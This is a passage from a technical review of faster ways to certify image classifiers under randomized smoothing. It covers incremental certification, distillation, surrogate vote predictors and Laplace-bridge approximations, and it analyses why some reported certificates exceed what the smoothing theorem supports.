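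This method saves samples in step 3. The sampling error in an estimated probability is largest at one half and shrinks towards zero as the probability does, by the rule of thumb given earlier. Ugare and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability of 0.5 to a given precision takes more than five times as many samples as estimating one of 0.05, and the networks disagree even less often than that. If they agree on all m copies, the upper bound on their rate of disagreement at a failure level of 0.001 is about 6.9/m, or 0.0069 for 1,000 copies. For 8-bit versions of Ugare and colleagues' networks, the average ζ from 1,000 copies was between 0.006 and 0.010. These values are close to the lowest bound that 1,000 copies can give, so the true rate of disagreement was probably lower.

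The student's certificate now depends on two bounds that could be wrong, the stored bound on p_A and the new bound on ζ. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure levels, so with 0.001 for each, the certificate has a failure level of 0.002. This limit holds even when the two errors are related, so the method can use the same noise for both bounds. Reusing the noise halves the time of step 2 because f does not have to run again.

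For the earlier input, f returned the top class on 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. The stored bound is 0.897 and the radius for g is 1.26σ. If the student is run on 1,000 of those copies and disagrees with f on two, the upper bound on disagreement is 0.0112. The student's top-class probability is then at least 0.886, and its radius is 1.20σ. Certifying the student from scratch with 1,000 copies, a 90% vote and the same failure level of 0.002 gives only 1.13σ. Reaching 1.20σ from scratch would take about 4,100 copies.

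The advantage disappears when f's vote is nearly unanimous. Suppose f gave the same label to all 100,000 copies, for a stored radius of 3.81σ. Even if the student never disagrees with f on 1,000 copies, subtracting 0.0069 from the stored bound lowers the radius to 2.46σ, because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Counting the student's votes directly gives 2.50σ from the same 1,000 passes. The method therefore certifies the student from scratch, still using m passes, when the stored bound exceeds a threshold. Ugare and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for ImageNet after trying several on validation images.

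### Speed-ups in practice

The 4.1-fold saving mentioned earlier was for an 8-bit ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1. Starting from stored results with n = 100,000, the method reached a given average radius on 500 images in 0.71 hours, while certifying the same network from scratch took 2.91 hours. For an 8-bit ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the method reached an average radius of 0.90 in 40.6 hours instead of 53.9, a saving of a quarter.

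Ugare and colleagues then ran a wider set of comparisons with n = 10,000 and 100 to 1,000 copies for the student. The table gives the average speed-up over fresh certification at equal average radius.

| Network and data | σ | 16-bit weights | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 1.97 | 1.83 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
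| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 3.02 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.00 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.01 |

Heavier noise helps because it makes votes less lopsided. At σ = 0.25, 36% of CIFAR-10 inputs exceeded the threshold for the fallback, compared with 3% at σ = 1. A larger n also helps when noise is heavy. For an 8-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, the average speed-up rose from 2.65-fold with n = 10,000 to 5.85-fold with n = 1,000,000, but at σ = 0.25 it never exceeded 1.3-fold. Heavier pruning hurts because the networks disagree more often. Removing 20% of the ResNet-50's weights raised the average ζ to between 0.07 and 0.09, and fresh certification was faster at the two lower noise levels. That is light pruning compared with the 90% in *HYDRA*, so the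 method suits small changes to a network and would be of little use for a student with a different design.

Across all the networks and noise levels, no 8-bit, 16-bit or pruned version lost more than one percentage point of smoothed accuracy. But the certified radius can never exceed the stored one, because ζ is always positive. In a test with a ResNet-20 at σ = 1, fresh certification gave the larger average radius once the student's budget reached 75% of n.

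These speed-ups exclude the time spent certifying f and apply only to inputs with stored results. For a new image, the developer would first have to run f on all n copies, which takes longer than certifying the student directly. Incremental certification therefore helps developers choose among compressed versions on a fixed test set but does not speed up the certification of new inputs after deployment.

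The ImageNet timings also show how much the speed of a quantized network depends on hardware. Ugare and colleagues used PyTorch, which did not support 8-bit networks on graphics cards, so they ran these networks on a central processor. Fresh certification of 500 images, with at most 50,000 copies each, took 53.9 hours, or at least 7.8 milliseconds per pass. Cohen and colleagues needed 1.1 milliseconds per pass for an uncompressed ResNet-50 on a graphics card from 2018.

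### Distillation that saves training time

Certified Robustness Transfer (Vaishnavi et al.) also produces a student, but its purpose is to reduce training time. Methods that give large certified radii train slowly. Vaishnavi and colleagues found that, for a ResNet-110, SmoothMix takes five times as long as standard training, and a method that attacks the smoothed classifier during training takes 46 times as long. Certified Robustness Transfer uses such a method once, to train a teacher. Each later network then learns from the teacher by minimizing the distance between their class probabilities on the same noisy images.

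Training three newer networks on CIFAR-10 with a SmoothMix-trained ResNet-110 as the teacher took a total of 11.7 hours, compared with 96.2 hours for training the same three directly with SmoothMix. The average speed-up was 8.06-fold. The students were no less robust. At radius 0.5 and σ = 0.25, their certified accuracies were between 58.3% and 59.4%, compared with 53.8% to 57.7% for the same networks trained directly and 57.4% for the teacher.

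At test time, the user smooths the student and runs CERTIFY on it as usual, so certification takes less compute only if a pass through the student takes less than a pass through the teacher. In some of the experiments, it takes more. When no robust teacher exists, the paper suggests training a small one first and transferring its robustness to the larger network. A ResNet-110 taught by a ResNet-20 reached an average radius of 0.540, close to the 0.550 from direct training, in about half the total time.

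The same procedure worked less well on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 taught by a ResNet-18 had an average radius of 0.661, barely above its teacher's 0.653 and far below the 0.799 from direct training. When the teacher was trained with a different method, both networks had an average radius of 0.684, compared with 0.820 from direct training. Vaishnavi and colleagues count these as successes because each student matches its teacher. But the students are a poor choice for anyone trying to reduce the computation needed for certification, since smoothing the ResNet-18 gives nearly the same average radius with less than half the arithmetic per pass.

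More recent distillation work has largely aimed at deterministic certificates, which bound a network's outputs over the whole ball without sampling. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) both train students that a verifier can prove robust, using teachers that withstand known attacks but have no such proof.

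### Classifying noisy images without cleaning them first

The base classifiers that need the most compute combine two networks. A diffusion model, which is a generative network trained to remove noise from images, cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. The theorem applies to the pair as a single f, so the certificate is valid, and the classifier needs no training on noisy images. But each of the thousands of passes now runs a large generative model. Some versions denoise each copy in many steps, repeat this several times, and take a vote among the results.

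*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) replaces the denoiser and the classifier with one network. A diffusion process connects each clean image to its noisier versions by a path. The network learns to produce matching internal representations for neighbouring points on the same path, and different ones for different images. After further training on labels, it classifies a noisy copy in one pass without first denoising it. *Consistency Purification* (2024) keeps a separate classifier but cuts the denoising to a single pass.

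*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* reports better performance than classical randomized smoothing, at a fraction of the cost of existing diffusion-based methods.

That saving is measured against an unusually slow baseline. A conventional noise-trained classifier also makes only one pass per noisy copy, so someone already using a small ResNet would save time only if the new network were faster than that ResNet.

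### The objection that a changed network has no guarantee

Kumari and colleagues doubt that pruning, quantization and distillation are legitimate ways to reduce the computation smoothing requires. Because these methods change the model, "the theoretical guarantees may not hold". They add that Incremental Randomized Smoothing and Certified Robustness Transfer give promising results but often lack theoretical justification.

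The first point is correct for certificates computed before the change, which do not carry over to the student. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which networks verified at full precision became vulnerable to attack after quantization. But the objection does not apply to a student that the developer has certified again.

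The second point is wrong about Incremental Randomized Smoothing, whose proof is the short inequality given above, but partly right about Certified Robustness Transfer. Vaishnavi and colleagues justify their training by showing that the student's average probability for the correct class is at least minus the gap between the teacher's probability and the student's. When training closes the gap, this lower bound is zero, which is true of any probability and so does not explain why the student becomes robust. A simpler and better argument is that the student's probability equals the teacher's minus the gap, so a small gap preserves most of the teacher's probability. The certificates depend on neither argument, because CERTIFY would have returned small radii or abstained if the transfer had failed.

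Changing a network can reduce the number of inputs that get a certificate. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) reports an example with deterministic verification, for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 and perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel value. Converting the network to 8-bit integers cut certified accuracy from 62.8% to 17.9%. When the network was trained to tolerate small changes in its weights, the same conversion lowered certified accuracy only from 60.7% to 58.3%.

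A similar collapse is unlikely under smoothing. In Xu and Singh's experiment, even 16-bit weights lowered the first network's ordinary accuracy from 79.2% to 67.2%, an oddly large loss for so small a change in precision. In Ugare and colleagues' nine networks, 16-bit weights left ordinary accuracy unchanged and lowered smoothed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Deterministic verifiers also have to bound the worst point in the ball, where a small change in the weights can have a large effect. Smoothing counts the labels a network gives to noisy copies of the input, so compression that changes 1% of those labels can lower p_A by at most 0.01.

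## Networks trained to predict the noisy vote

Smoothing a student makes each forward pass faster, but every new input still needs thousands of passes. A surrogate removes nearly all of them. Its developer runs the full sampling procedure once on a set of training images, records the votes, and trains a network to predict them from the clean image alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced this method, called Accelerated Smoothing, in February 2024. Park and colleagues, who published their own surrogate in 2026, describe it as the only earlier one of its kind. Accelerated Smoothing used about a thousandth of the passes that sampling needs, and its average certified radius was 6 to 11% smaller. But its radii lack the guarantee that the formula used to compute them normally provides.

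### Recording the votes

Bhardwaj and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and base classifiers trained on noisy images, at noise levels of 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. For each training image, they ran the base classifier f on 100,000 noisy copies and recorded the share of votes for each of the ten classes. This took 180 to 190 hours. At their measured speed of 11.5 seconds per image, that is about the time needed to process all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images at one noise level, so all four levels probably took four times as long. Training the surrogate took another 15 to 70 minutes.

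The surrogate, h, is a residual network with 20, 56 or 110 layers. It reads the clean image and returns a predicted vote share for each class. Training minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted shares h and the recorded shares C:

JS(h, C) = ½ KL(h ‖ M) + ½ KL(C ‖ M), with M = (h + C)/2.

Here KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P_k ln(P_k/M_k) over all classes, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The loss is zero only if the predicted and recorded shares match in every class.

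A small loss does not guarantee a small error in the radius. With two classes and σ = 0.25, predicting 0.99 when the recorded share is 0.999 gives a loss of about 0.002, and so does predicting 0.615 when the recorded share is 0.55. The first mistake changes the radius by 0.19 and the second by only 0.04, because Φ⁻¹ is steeper near 1. Park and colleagues later compared this loss, and the random starting weights used with it, with alternatives.

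Recording the votes on the images used to train f may also bias the predictions. A network usually classifies noisy copies of its training images more consistently than noisy copies of new ones, so a surrogate trained on those votes could predict shares that are too high for new images. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test for this.

They tested whether a single round of sampling gives a stable target by repeating the 100,000 draws 50 times on 50 images. They report a variance of up to 4.4% of the sample size, which makes the targets look noisier than they are because variance is measured in squared votes. The standard deviation is at most about 66 votes in 100,000, so the recorded shares are accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point, and any sizeable error in the radii has to come from the surrogate.

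### From predicted votes to a radius

For a new image, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run PREDICT with 100 noisy copies to find g's class. Abstain if the vote is inconclusive.
2. Run h once on the clean image and multiply its output by N = 100,000 to get predicted vote counts.
3. Abstain if the class with the highest predicted count differs from the class in step 1.
4. Put the predicted count and N into the Clopper–Pearson formula. If the result exceeds one half, return σΦ⁻¹(result) as the radius. Otherwise abstain.

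The table compares the ResNet-20 surrogate with real sampling. The middle columns give certified accuracy in percent.

| σ | Method | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | Average certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 100,000 copies | 63.2 | 43.1 | 25.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.435 |
| 0.25 | Surrogate | 58.5 | 42.3 | 20.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.390 |
| 0.25 | 100 copies | 50.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.206 |
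| 0.50 | 100,000 copies | 54.9 | 42.7 | 32.4 | 21.9 | 8.0 | 0.524 |
| 0.50 | Surrogate | 52.0 | 43.1 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 5.5 | 0.494 |
| 0.50 | 100 copies | 44.0 | 30.8 | 15.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.275 |
| 1.00 | 100,000 copies | 44.0 | 36.2 | 29.5 | 23.2 | 13.7 | 0.541 |
| 1.00 | Surrogate | 38.8 | 34.0 | 28.6 | 23.0 | 13.4 | 0.499 |
| 1.00 | 100 copies | 29.5 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 12.1 | 3.6 | 0.271 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues chose 100 copies as their baseline because it takes a similar amount of time. This baseline is easy to beat because even 100 unanimous votes cannot certify a radius above 1.50σ, which explains all the zeros in its rows. With 1,000 copies, the largest radius that can be certified rises to 2.46σ, and certification took 129 milliseconds.

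The surrogate took 18 milliseconds per image, compared with 11,462 for 100,000 copies, making it about 637 times faster. It is unclear whether the 18 milliseconds include the 100-copy check in step 1. Certifying with 100 copies took 39 milliseconds by itself, so the full procedure might take up to 57 milliseconds, which would still be about 200 times faster than using 100,000 copies.

### A confidence bound on votes nobody counted

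The Clopper–Pearson formula corrects for sampling error in a real count of votes. Step 4 doesn't draw the 100,000 copies. It multiplies the network's output by 100,000 to get the count, so the error in that count is the network's prediction error, which the formula doesn't account for. Running step 4 again on the same image always gives the same bound, which is either below p_A or above it, so the α of 0.001 is not the probability that the bound is too high.

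Suppose σ = 0.25 and the surrogate predicts a share of 0.98 for an image whose true p_A is 0.93. The formula lowers 0.98 by about 0.0014 and returns a radius of 0.51, but the true p_A supports a radius of only 0.37. For the certificate to be sound, the prediction would have to be within 0.0014 of the true p_A, but it is off by 0.05.

In real sampling, a larger N gives a tighter bound because it brings more evidence. When a network predicts the vote, N is just a number the user enters, so raising it from 100,000 to ten million would increase the reported radius from 0.506 to 0.513 without any additional passes through f.

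The procedure uses the 100 real votes in step 1 only to choose the class, so they do not correct the bound. They could at least have been used to detect the error. With a true p_A of 0.93, about seven of the 100 votes would go to other classes. If p_A were 0.98, seven or more would do so only about 0.4% of the time.

### How often the radius is too large

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared predicted and sampled radii image by image, counting only images where both radii exceeded 0.25. The shares below are percentages of the whole test set.

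| σ | Layers in surrogate | Radius too large | Average excess | Radius too small | Average shortfall | Average certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 20 | 20.8 | 0.139 | 33.1 | 0.126 | 0.390 |
| 0.25 | 56 | 19.2 | 0.124 | 35.4 | 0.124 | 0.386 |
| 0.25 | 110 | 18.7 | 0.116 | 35.6 | 0.123 | 0.383 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 22.9 | 0.205 | 26.7 | 0.213 | 0.494 |
| 0.50 | 56 | 21.4 | 0.173 | 28.5 | 0.199 | 0.487 |
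| 0.50 | 110 | 20.0 | 0.157 | 30.1 | 0.185 | 0.483 |

A predicted radius above the sampled one can still be correct, because the sampled radius is a lower bound on the radius that the true p_A supports. With 100,000 copies, the gap between those two is small. For p_A = 0.98 and σ = 0.25, the true radius is 0.513 and sampling typically certifies 0.506, a gap of 0.007. The ResNet-20 surrogate's average excess of 0.139 is about twenty times as large, so the gap can explain only a small part of it.

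The rest of the excess does not mean that an attack exists, because the theorem is conservative, but no proof supports the extra radius.

The error table probably understates how often the surrogate overestimates the radius, because it leaves out images for which sampling gave a radius below 0.25 or none at all. The shares in its first row add up to 53.9%, the share of test images on which both radii exceeded 0.25. Yet the same surrogate correctly classified and certified 58.5% at that radius. If the two figures cover the same images, at least 4.6% of the test set received a radius of 0.25 or more that sampling did not support.

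Certified accuracy does not show most of the surrogate's errors, because lost and gained certificates nearly cancel in the total. At σ = 0.50 and r = 0.5, the surrogate certifies 43.1% of images and sampling certifies 42.7%, even though some images lost a certificate they deserved and others gained one they should not have had.

The average radius is also misleading because overestimates raise it. At σ = 0.25, the average fell from 0.390 with a 20-layer surrogate to 0.383 with a 110-layer one, but the larger network also overestimated less often and by less. The share of overestimates times their average size is 0.029 for the smaller network and 0.022 for the larger. That difference of 0.007 matches the whole drop in the average radius, so the apparent loss may be mostly a reduction in unsupported radii. Sun and colleagues distrusted the average for other reasons, but this one matters more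 for surrogates, which can overestimate the radius.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) later tested Accelerated Smoothing on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 with a noise-trained base classifier. At r = 1.0, the surrogate certified 30.4% of images, while sampling with 100,000 copies certified 21.8%. Sampling slack explains roughly half a percentage point of that gap. If both results use the same f, most of the other eight points must come from inflated radii, although the table presents them as better robustness. The surrogate took 0.4 seconds per image and sampling took 9.8, a smaller speed-up than in the original experiments. The paper does note that Accelerated Smoothing lacks formal guarantees.

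### The defence of Accelerated Smoothing

Bhardwaj and colleagues stress that g still makes the prediction and that the surrogate's top class must match it. This ensures that the label is g's, but the radius can still be wrong, because two classifiers can both label an image a cat while one gives that class 93% of the vote and the other 98%.

They also point out that the surrogate underestimates the radius more often than it overestimates it. That would reassure only someone who needs the average radius over a test set, because a certificate is about one image, and the user can't tell whether that image is among the third whose radius is too small or the fifth whose radius is too large.

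The network also tends to inflate the certificates of fragile images. At σ = 0.25, the images with overestimated radii had an average sampled radius of 0.533, compared with 0.785 for those with underestimated radii. This pattern is expected if the network cannot fully tell robust images from fragile ones and so pulls its predictions towards the middle. Relative to the sampled radius, the average error was 32.7% for overestimates and 16.8% for underestimates.

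Bhardwaj and colleagues concede that the method's main weakness is a lack of mathematical understanding and that the surrogate's estimates need a stronger framework. They also list two other drawbacks. Sampling the training set takes time, and the surrogate doesn't indicate how certain it is, so users can't tell which predictions to distrust. They suggest using Bayesian neural networks, which attach an uncertainty to each output, to decide how many real samples an image needs. This could direct sampling to doubtful images, but the uncertainty would itself be a prediction that still has to be checked against real votes.

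### Why a few real votes are not enough

Statisticians have studied the same mistake in other settings. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that when researchers treat a model's predictions as data, their confidence intervals may be "narrow but centered on the wrong quantity". The remedy is to also collect some real observations, use them to estimate the prediction error, and correct for it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that these corrected intervals are valid whatever model supplies the predictions, and that better predictions make them narrower.

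Applied to a single image, the remedy saves nothing here. Let v₁, …, v_m be real votes on m noisy copies, each equal to 1 if f returns class A and 0 otherwise, and let h_A be the surrogate's predicted share. The corrected estimate is the prediction plus the average observed error:

h_A + (1/m) Σ(vᵢ − h_A) = (1/m) Σ vᵢ.

The prediction cancels out, leaving an ordinary vote over m copies with the full sampling error of a small m. The surrogate returns one number per image, so it cannot account for differences in f's votes across noisy copies. Incremental Randomized Smoothing avoids this by running both networks on the same noisy copies, but that again takes many passes per image.

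A surrogate can therefore save forward passes only if its errors on other images help predict its error on the image being certified. Measuring those errors on a calibration set can support a guarantee about the average over many images, which is weaker than the guarantee for each image that Accelerated Smoothing appeared to offer.

### Learning the average without counting votes

The one-epoch retraining in *Adversarial Boot Camp* is a shortened version of an earlier method, which also needs no recorded votes. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, used the fact that averaging a function over Gaussian noise has the same effect as letting heat spread through it for a fixed time. They divided that time into five steps. In each step, a new network v learns to stay close to the previous one, f_k, while a penalty discourages steep changes:

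minimize the average of ½‖v(x) − f_k(x)‖² + λ(hσ²/2)‖∇v(x)‖².

In this formula, h is the step length, here one fifth, and λ is a multiplier that sets the strength of the penalty. On CIFAR-10, the five steps took five times as long as training the original network. On ImageNet, each step took about two days, and the researchers had to stop early. This is still far less computation than counting 100,000 votes for every training image.

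The link to the Gaussian average is loose in practice. The heat equation has to hold at every point of the input space, but the training loss covers only the training images. Campbell and colleagues also set λ to 5 on CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet. These values keep the first term from overwhelming the penalty during training, but they are not derived from the heat equation.

Their one-pass certificate, which is valid only for exact averages, gives a radius of σ√(π/2) times the gap between the two highest outputs, so the radius can never exceed about 1.25σ. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1, the median radius was 0.094. Fooling the network took median perturbations of 0.77 with one attack and 0.54 with another, well beyond the stated radius. But fooling an undefended network took 0.71 and 0.49 with the same attacks, so the test provides little evidence about whether the formula holds for v.

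## Replacing the noise samples with a formula, and a ceiling no approximation may exceed

Accelerated Smoothing needs more than a week of sampling before its developer can train the surrogate. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which Lin and colleagues published in April 2026, skips that stage. It uses the network's derivatives at the clean image to calculate how noise should affect the output, and it is meant for networks trained without noise. It is fast, but most of the certificates it reports for such networks are larger than the smoothing theorem allows.

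### From pixel noise to a radius

The method splits f into a feature extractor, φ, which is every layer except the last, and a matrix W, which holds the last layer's weights. Multiplying the features by W gives the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into class probabilities. For an image x, the procedure is:

1. Run φ once on the clean image and compute its Jacobian, J, a table of how fast each feature changes with each pixel value.
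2. Assume that the features keep changing at those rates however large the noise is, so that φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + Jε.
3. Multiply by W. Gaussian noise in the pixels now gives Gaussian logits, whose mean is the clean image's logits and whose covariance is σ²WJJᵀWᵀ.
4. Widen that covariance to allow for uncertainty about W, estimated from how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights.
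5. Convert the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, each draw from which is a list of class probabilities that sum to one. The class with the largest Dirichlet parameter becomes the label.
6. Draw 100,000 lists, count how often the chosen class has the highest probability, and put the count into the Clopper–Pearson and radius formulas.

The conversion in step 5 is called the Laplace bridge. Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020), in *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, adapted it from earlier work by David MacKay to avoid sampling when a network's weights are uncertain. For K classes whose logits have means μ_k and variances Σ_kk, the Dirichlet parameters are

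α_k = (1/Σ_kk) [1 − 2/K + (exp(μ_k)/K²)(exp(−μ₁) + … + exp(−μ_K))].

The formula ignores correlations between logits. Hobbhahn and colleagues had no analytic estimate of its error, so they compared it with samples from three Gaussians, each with three classes.

On an Nvidia A100 graphics card at σ = 0.5, Lin and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 image in 0.7 seconds, compared with 9.8 seconds when sampling 100,000 noisy copies. An ImageNet image took 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5. The speed-up was larger on small devices, which cannot process many copies in parallel. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, the time for a compact network called SqueezeNet fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4, a factor of 494.

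The graphics-card figures are less impressive when compared with sampling on a smaller budget. At the speeds in the same table, 0.7 seconds is enough for about 7,000 real passes on CIFAR-10, and 10.8 seconds is enough for about 8,700 on ImageNet. For an input with a 90% vote, that many passes certify a radius only 4 to 5% below the true one, with the full guarantee. On the Raspberry Pi, 1.4 seconds is enough for only about 200 passes, which cannot certify a radius above 1.83σ even if they all agree.

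### The ceiling

For a given f, σ and image, p_A is a fixed number, and no certificate based on p_A alone can guarantee a radius larger than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). A formula that estimates p_A may be faster than sampling, but it cannot validly certify a larger radius.

Extra facts about f can raise the ceiling. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* gets tighter certificates by using a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing has no such limit to use and puts an estimate of p_A into the ordinary formula, so the ordinary ceiling applies.

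Sampling shows where that ceiling is. At σ = 0.5, an image with a true radius of 0.5 typically gets a sampled radius of about 0.493 from 100,000 copies. If another method certifies many more images on the same network, most of the extra certificates must therefore be above the ceiling. Lin and colleagues report these certified accuracies, in percent, for networks trained without noise:

| Data and method, σ = 0.5 | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 |
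| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 8.4 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4 | 83.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 |
| ImageNet, 100,000 copies | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 67.0 | 62.5 | 58.2 | 46.5 |

At radius 0.5, at least 80.3% of the CIFAR-10 images have a certificate that sampling does not support.

This assumes that both rows use the same network, and small gaps in the table may well come from differences in training. Another sampling method, which differs mainly in having tighter confidence bounds, scores 4.7% at radius 0.5, and tighter bounds could hardly add almost four points with this many copies. But none of the clean-trained CIFAR-10 networks certified by sampling exceeds 4.7% at that radius, so differences in training cannot plausibly explain 81.1%. (Accelerated Smoothing failed the same check earlier.)

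The shortcut of setting the runner-up's probability to 1 − p_A does not explain the gap either. The correct class gets a majority of the sampled votes on only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images. On the others, p_A is at most about one half, and the remaining votes are split among nine classes, so the runner-up must have at least a ninth of them, or 5.6% of the total. Even the full two-probability formula then gives a radius of no more than 0.40, so at most about 8.4% of the images could have a valid certificate for the correct label at radius 0.5.

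The scores are low because a clean-trained network has a low p_A under this much noise, and smoothing it gives a poor classifier. Sampling is not the cause, so a better estimate of p_A would also be low.

### Reading the certificate as a claim about the undefended network

The theorem does not support a certificate for f itself, run once on an image without added noise, because it concerns the vote of f over noisy copies of the image. Perhaps the certificate should still be read that way, since the 85.4% at radius 0 is plausible as an ordinary network's accuracy on clean images.

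Attack results also contradict the claim. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-110, the architecture in the CIFAR-10 rows above, on clean images and attacked it with DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. They found it substantially less robust than smoothed networks with the same architecture. Yet Lin and colleagues report 41.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for such a smoothed network and about twice that for the undefended one.

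Another example is the undefended CIFAR-10 network from the previous section, which Campbell and colleagues fooled with a median perturbation of 0.49 using one attack. No sound method could have certified much more than half of its images at radius 0.5. The ResNet-110 is a different network, but ordinary training would have had to make it far more robust for the 81.1% figure to be correct.

Both readings are valid for one kind of classifier, a linear f with two classes. Cohen and colleagues show that g is then identical to f and that σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is exactly the distance from x to the class boundary. Steps 1 to 3 treat every network as if it were linear, so without the later steps, a two-class version of the method would return the distance to the boundary of the linear approximation, whatever σ was.

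For a curved network, that distance is an estimate and can be much too large. Suppose a network's output is almost flat at x but changes steeply a short distance away. The Jacobian is then close to zero, the calculated noise in the logits almost vanishes, and the image gets a very large radius even though a small perturbation would change its label.

### Errors in the formula

The linear approximation is most reliable for small changes, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 28, more than fifty times the radius of 0.5 being certified.

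Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, tested how well linear approximations predict the noisy vote. They estimated the probability that noise leaves the network's clean prediction unchanged, a quantity that *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) had estimated by sampling. With two classes, their simplest formula is

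p ≈ Φ(margin / (σ × length of the margin's gradient)),

where the margin is the gap between the two logits. With more classes, it uses a joint normal distribution that keeps the correlations between the gaps. A second version replaces the clean margins and gradients with averages over about five noisy copies, which makes the linear approximation hold better at a distance from x.

For 50 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.1, voting with 10,000 noisy copies took almost 20 minutes on a graphics card. The simple formula took 2 seconds, and the averaged version took 6 seconds. Both formulas were more accurate at lower noise levels. They also stayed accurate up to higher noise levels on networks trained to be robust, because those networks are closer to linear. Han and colleagues recommend their estimates for understanding and debugging models and do not offer them as certificates.

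Laplace-Bridged Smoothing adds a further error when it converts the Gaussian to a Dirichlet. To isolate it, take a two-class network that really is linear, so that steps 1 to 3 are exact, and leave out the weight uncertainty. Let the two logits be u and −u, and suppose that noise gives u a mean of m and a standard deviation of s. The network returns the first class whenever u is positive, so p_A = Φ(m/s). If m and s are equal, p_A is 84.1% and the true radius is 1σ, however large the two numbers are. The bridge formula and 100,000 draws give:

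| Value of m and s | True p_A | Share of draws won by the first class | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 84.2% | 0.99σ |
| 1 | 84.1% | 94.4% | 1.56σ |
| 2 | 84.1% | 99.7% | 2.69σ |
| 5 | 84.1% | over 99.99% | 3.79σ |

Multiplying both logits by the same number changes neither the labels nor the distance to the boundary, but it nearly quadruples the certified radius. The Dirichlet parameter for the first class is (1 + exp(2m))/(4s²), which grows exponentially with the mean m but shrinks only with the square of the spread s. For large logits, almost all the draws therefore give the same label, even though 16% of real noisy copies would get the other one. Han and colleagues' formula gives the correct 84.1% in every row.

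Networks trained only on clean images often have large gaps between their logits. Such inflated gaps would explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls only from 85.4% at radius 0 to 75.2% at radius 1.0, where certification requires a p_A of at least 97.7%.

As with Accelerated Smoothing, the confidence bound does not correct any of this, because it covers only the sampling error in the Dirichlet draws. In the last row of the table, a million draws would raise the radius further above the ceiling.

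### What the divergence theorem covers

Lin and colleagues support the conversion with a theorem that bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure used earlier to train the surrogate, between the class probabilities implied by the Gaussian logits and those drawn from the Dirichlet. To leading order, the bound is proportional to the size of the logits' covariance. The theorem assumes that this covariance is small, as in the first row of the table. They argue that variances are typically small in the cases that matter for certification, but the collapse of the real vote at σ = 0.5 suggests that noise moves a clean-trained network's logits far.

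The proof also uses a different Dirichlet from the algorithm. Its parameters are chosen to match the mean and covariance of the class probabilities, while the algorithm's come from the bridge formula. The theorem assumes Gaussian logits, so it does not cover the error from treating the network as linear.

Even with a small divergence, the certificate would need a safety margin to be sound. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.02 allows the top class's share of the draws to be wrong by up to ten percentage points, and the algorithm makes no deduction for this.

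### The case for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin and colleagues start from two problems with sampling. It is too slow for many small devices that have to make decisions in real time. It also gives useful certificates only if the network can classify noisy images, which usually requires training it on such images. That training takes time, can lower accuracy on clean images, and prevents users from certifying a network they have downloaded. The theorem applies to any classifier, so it is reasonable to want a method that works on any classifier in practice.

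Putting a denoiser in front of a clean-trained classifier, as described earlier, is already a valid way to certify it. The denoiser changes f, so the real p_A can rise, whereas Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports a higher p_A without changing f. However, the denoiser makes each pass slower, so it does not help with small devices.

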